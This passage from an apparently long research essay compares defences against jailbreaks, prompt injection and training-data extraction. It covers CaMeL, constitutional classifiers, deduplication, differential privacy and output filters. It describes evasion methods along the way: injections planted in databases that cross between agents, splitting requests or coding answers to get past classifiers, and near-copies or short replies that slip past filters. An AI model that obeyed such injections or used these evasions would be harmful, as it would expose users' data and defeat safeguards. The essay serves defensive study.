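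Longer reasoning didn't reliably stop attackers from getting harmful answers. The attacking program often found a version of the request that wasn't clearly against the rules. For example, if a student asks for help with plagiarism, even human judges may disagree about whether the reply gives general information or enough detail to commit it.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety policy to the law. More time to think helps a judge apply a clear law but can't repair a vague one. Longer reasoning also helped models resist attempts to make them break clear-cut rules from OpenAI's specification. The important difference in their results is therefore between clear and vague rules, and some jailbreaks target clear ones. This suggests that the two attacks partly share a remedy, while vague policies remain a separate difficulty for jailbreaks.

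*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar division in open models. With more reasoning, the models generally resisted prompt injection and system prompt extraction better, but their results on harmful requests stayed about the same.

The results of Zheng and colleagues are starker. Before any hierarchy training, they tested their five models with reasoning switched off and on. Attack success rates changed as follows:

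| Model | Jailbreaks, off → on | Injections, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% → 90.0% | 77.9% → 59.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.1% → 86.7% | 74.3% → 55.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% → 81.6% | 71.6% → 51.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.3% → 29.7% | 33.7% → 12.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88.2% → 90.7% | 58.8% → 38.7% |

In every model, reasoning made injections less successful and jailbreaks more successful. This resembles the double dissociation in the imagined models, except that here each model has the same weights with and without reasoning.

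The largest change, in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is the hardest to interpret. With reasoning off, the model complied with only 60.8% of harmless prompts, so its low jailbreak rate came partly from refusing too much. Over-refusal doesn't explain the results for the three Qwen3 models, which complied with more than 96% of harmless prompts with reasoning on or off.

A more likely explanation is that only one of the tests gave the models a rule to reason about. In Tensor Trust, the system prompt states a rule and the attack contradicts it, so a model that thinks before answering can notice the conflict. The jailbreak test in this comparison had no written safety policy, so the model could reason about how to carry out the request but had no instruction in the context to refuse. If this explanation is right, reasoning with a clear policy in the context should make both attacks succeed less often. Researchers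 could test this by keeping the policy in place and switching reasoning on and off.

These results count against the idea that one weakness determines how well both attacks work. Reasoning could still reduce a shared weakness while also making models better at carrying out harmful requests, but that second effect would be specific to jailbreaks.

### Why scores across model versions prove little

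System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, might offer a simpler test. If jailbreak and injection scores improve together from one version to the next, the developer may have fixed a weakness common to both.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5. These evaluations cover user wellbeing and bias as well as requests that touch on Anthropic's usage policy, so a single overall safety score would combine several different skills. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the next system card, puts safeguards and harmlessness in a different chapter from prompt injection.

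Even if the scores did rise together, that wouldn't show that both attacks exploit the same weakness. A new version usually differs from the old one in its pre-training data, size, reasoning and safety training, and its developer has probably trained it against both attacks, so each score could have risen for a different reason.

The score may also reflect safeguards outside the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block some exchanges about biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak could therefore fail on Fable and work on Mythos even though their weights are the same. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but such a result depends on the classifiers as well as the model's training.

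A company could learn much more by training two extra copies of a new model, one without the jailbreak examples and one without the injection examples. If the copy without injection examples still resisted injections better than a copy trained on neither, the jailbreak training would have transferred. The company could then check that the copy hadn't just started to refuse more.

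## What defences that stop only one attack show about causes

In those experiments, researchers try to make the model itself more resistant. Many strong defences instead restrict what a model can do, check what it writes or keep certain text out of its weights. Most of them stop one attack and probably do little about the others. This looks like evidence that the attacks have separate causes, but its strength depends on how each defence works.

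### Planning before reading

CaMeL is a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but can't use tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. Before either model processes the email, the privileged model writes a short program that fetches it, has the quarantined model find the address, and sends the reminder there. If the email contains a command to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it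 can only return an address, and the program has no step that forwards anything.

An attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, a flaw the DeepMind researchers found in Willison's original design. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value with its source and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted. A policy can then allow the program to send mail only to known addresses, or make it ask the user first.

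*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks. In later tests, CaMeL was as secure but completed a smaller share of tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies switched on, it blocked every attack and completed 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with the policies off.

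Garby and colleagues also separated the effects of the planning and the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call. For instance, an attacker can't steal money through the payment tool if the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. Planning before reading is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47, the program already contained the steps the attacker needed, so security depended on the policies.

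CaMeL has most trouble when following a document is the task. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. With the policies off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instruction it found in the file, which gave the attacker access to every tool. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two injections that succeeded in the original CaMeL evaluation was also a payment that the user had told the agent to take from a document. (The other was hardly an attack, since the agent merely quoted a hotel review containing the words that AgentDojo counted as a success.)

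An attacker can also exploit a plan without changing it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model has to plan for every screen the agent might meet, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A fake cookie notice in an advert could still send the agent to a malicious website, because the plan included closing cookie notices.

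Strict policies can stop some attacks of this kind. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that corrupt the data an agent relies on instead of adding commands. A strict version of CaMeL stopped all of them, while the other defences let through 22.2% to 50.0%. But complete policies are much harder to write for real applications than for a benchmark.

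Simpler designs also limit what an agent can do. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", which Willison recommends, an agent should not work unsupervised if it can do all three of these in one session: read untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate with the outside world.

### When agents give each other instructions

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised ones. They adapted AgentDojo to these systems and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent ran it.

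All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, the main agent had to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. It summarised the applicants' information from a database agent and pasted the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The summary carried a command that an attacker had planted in the database, and the notification agent treated it as part of its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model then added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

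Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, after which no attack succeeded. The earlier failure shows that CaMeL had not made the model any better at recognising a stranger's command, because the privileged model obeyed the command once it arrived.

CaMeL should do little against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL and keeps its assumption that the user's prompt is trustworthy. A user who disguises a request for a phishing email as a story is instructing the privileged model, as users are supposed to. A policy might stop the assistant from sending the email to strangers, but the user could copy the text and send it another way. CaMeL also probably wouldn't stop a user who pastes in the start of a news article and asks for the rest, because the model can recite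 it without tools or outside data. These predictions are based on CaMeL's design, not on test results.

### Screening for dangerous content

Anthropic's main published defence against jailbreaks is a set of classifiers, models that check conversations and block harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Its developers wrote a "constitution" that defines harmful and acceptable kinds of content, used language models to generate examples of each, and trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output.

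According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, this version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. Outsiders invited to attack it found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the older design. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking text, or get the model to answer in coded language that looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. These tricks can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

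The newer classifiers judge each answer together with the request that led to it. To save computing power, the final system starts with a linear probe on the hidden states that the model has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides whether to block the answer. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack successive versions:

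| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

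A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody succeeded on all eight questions. The fall in computation is large, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could be partly luck. Expert attackers working outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

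These classifiers screen only for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would block an injected command that made the model explain how to build such a weapon, but they wouldn't stop the model from forwarding an inbox or reciting a novel. They also miss many jailbreaks, such as those that ask for a phishing email.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are narrow partly because of what it trained them to detect. With a different constitution, a company could train a classifier to recognise phishing emails or passages from famous books. Prompt injection would be harder to cover, because the classifier would have to identify who requested an action as well as what the action was.

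### Removing duplicates from the training data

A model is much more likely to memorize a passage that appears many times in its training data. Developers can therefore make extraction harder by removing repeated text before training (deduplication).

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without strings of 50 tokens that occurred more than once. Both kinds of deduplication reduced memorization. But no practical method catches every duplicate in hundreds of gigabytes of text, partly because a duplicate can reasonably be defined in several ways.

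Deduplication didn't help in another comparison. The Pythia models come in ordinary and deduplicated versions, and Nasr and colleagues included both when they prompted open models with random fragments of Wikipedia. These are the results for a billion tokens of output from each model:

| Model | Share of output memorized | Different memorized sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 |
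| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

The deduplicated models produced slightly more memorized text than the ordinary ones. The researchers estimated that more prompting would extract about 5% less memorized text from the deduplicated version of the smaller model than from the ordinary version, and almost the same amount from both versions of the larger model.

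Nasr and colleagues blame deduplication that was too coarse. If a developer removes only duplicate documents, a software licence pasted into thousands of different web pages stays in the data thousands of times. So the Pythia results show that training on data labelled "deduplicated" doesn't guarantee less extraction, not that repetition is harmless.

### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

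Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Pr is the probability over the random choices made during training. ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is an extra allowance, usually close to zero. Smaller values give a stronger guarantee. Developers usually achieve it by capping how far each training example can move the weights and adding random noise to every update.

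Suppose one record contains a phone number. Let S be the set of models that would reveal the number in response to a particular prompt. If training without the record produces such a model with probability one in a billion, then with ε = 1, training with the record does so with probability at most 2.72 in a billion, plus δ. The same limit holds for any prompt fixed in advance, including a jailbreak. An attacker may get past a model's refusal to reveal the number, but training on the record makes the model hardly more likely to contain it.

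The guarantee weakens quickly when a passage appears in several records. With k copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). For 20 copies and ε = 1, the limit in the example rises from 2.72 in a billion to almost one in two, before counting δ. Developers therefore have good reason to combine differential privacy with deduplication.

The inequality doesn't restrict how a model treats instructions. A training procedure could ignore its data and always produce the same email assistant, one that obeys every command in every email and never refuses a request. Changing one record wouldn't change the result, so the procedure would satisfy the inequality with ε and δ both equal to zero. It would be perfectly private but give no protection against prompt injection. A realistic private model could also learn what phishing emails are like, because that knowledge comes from many records and doesn't depend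 on any one of them.

In 2022, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues noted in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that nobody trained the best large models with differential privacy because it made them worse. Google has since released a small model, with one billion parameters, that was trained with differential privacy throughout (*VaultGemma*, 2025). Its developers warn that using the method only in fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model memorized in pre-training.

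### Blocking copies in the output

A company can also leave memorized text in the model and filter it out of the answers. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence found in the training data, the filter sets its probability to zero, so the model outputs a different one. This prevents the model from exactly copying any sequence on the filter's list.

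When a filter blocked exact copies of training text, the model often produced a near-copy instead, with a spelling mistake, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". Users could get near-copies from GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant which has its own filter, by asking for the same code with French variable names. An exact filter may miss most memorized text. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that approximate copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones in tests of the Gemma 3 models. Filters can also miss text that arrives in small pieces. When Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from commercial models, limiting the length of each reply helped them avoid the output filters.

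Another approach is unlearning, in which developers adjust a finished model's weights to remove particular text. If it works, it has the same effect as never having trained on the text. But it is hard to tell whether the text is gone or only harder to reach. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models output long passages after fine-tuning that they had seemed unable to produce before.

### Comparing the defences

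The table summarises each defence's effect on each attack. "Predicted" means the entry follows from how the defence works, and "unknown" means there is no test or clear prediction. Hierarchy training and the patch for repeated words are included for comparison.

| Defence | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Training data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Predicted: little effect | Tested by Peters-Gill and colleagues: success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% | Predicted: no effect |
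| Weapons classifiers | Tested by Cunningham and colleagues: one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts | Predicted: blocks only commands that produce weapons content | Predicted: no effect on ordinary text |
| Deduplication | Predicted: no effect | Predicted: no effect | Tested: less memorization in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, but no clear reduction in Nasr and colleagues' Pythia results |
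| Differential privacy | Predicted: little effect | Predicted: little effect | Predicted: strong protection for text in a single record |
| Filter for exact copies | Predicted: no effect | Predicted: no effect | Tested by Ippolito and colleagues: stops exact copies but not near-copies |
| Hierarchy training | Tested by Zheng and colleagues with a written policy: success fell from 64.1% to 41.3% | Tested by Zheng and colleagues: success fell from 49.1% to 32.6% | Unknown |
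| Patch for repeated words | Predicted: no effect on ordinary jailbreaks | Predicted: no effect | Tested by Yona and colleagues on a few examples: the model kept repeating the word; effect on extraction unknown |

Hierarchy training is the only defence here that has been tested against more than one attack. The others look narrow mostly because people predict that they would not stop other attacks. These predictions are reasonable, but researchers have had little incentive to test them, since nobody expects a filter for copied text to stop a phishing email.

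### Containing harm and removing a cause

CaMeL and the output filters are weak evidence about whether the attacks share a cause, even if every prediction in the table is right. When Peters-Gill and colleagues added CaMeL, the success rate of their injections against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. CaMeL left the model's weights unchanged and limited what could happen when the model read a planted command.

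Suppose a bank clerk believes a con artist's story and transfers a customer's savings. The bank then requires a second signature on large transfers. The next week, the same clerk believes another story and reads out a customer's address over the phone. The signature rule didn't prevent this because it only protects money. That doesn't show that the two mistakes had different causes, since the clerk made both by being too trusting.

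CaMeL would be just as narrow if jailbreaks and injections came from one weakness inside the model, so its narrowness doesn't show that they have separate causes. The same is true of the weapons classifiers, which check the model's answers without making it less willing to write them, and of the filter for exact copies, which leaves the copied text in the weights.

CaMeL comes close to a working version of the imagined ranking model, because an outsider's text can't add steps to the plan but a user can still disguise a harmful request. However, it doesn't remove every confusion about sources. If a user forged the model's own reasoning, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, CaMeL would pass the forgery straight to the privileged model.

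Deduplication and differential privacy are better evidence because they change what the model stores. Extraction needs memorized text, but prompt injection can work with a command that wasn't in the training data.

Removing everything about nerve agents from the training data would also stop some jailbreaks, but it wouldn't explain why jailbreaks work. In training data extraction, by contrast, the memorized passage is both what the attacker wants and most of the reason a base model continues the opening words as it does. Knowledge of nerve agents can't explain in the same way why a model answers a question it has learned to refuse.

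A direct test would strengthen the argument, because the deduplication studies used base models, which have no refusals to jailbreak. Researchers could train two assistants in the same way, one on ordinary data and one on thoroughly deduplicated data, and try all three attacks on both. If only extraction became harder, deduplication would have removed one of its causes without removing the causes of the other attacks. That result would settle the question only for how models store training data, not for how attackers get past a model's training to withhold it.
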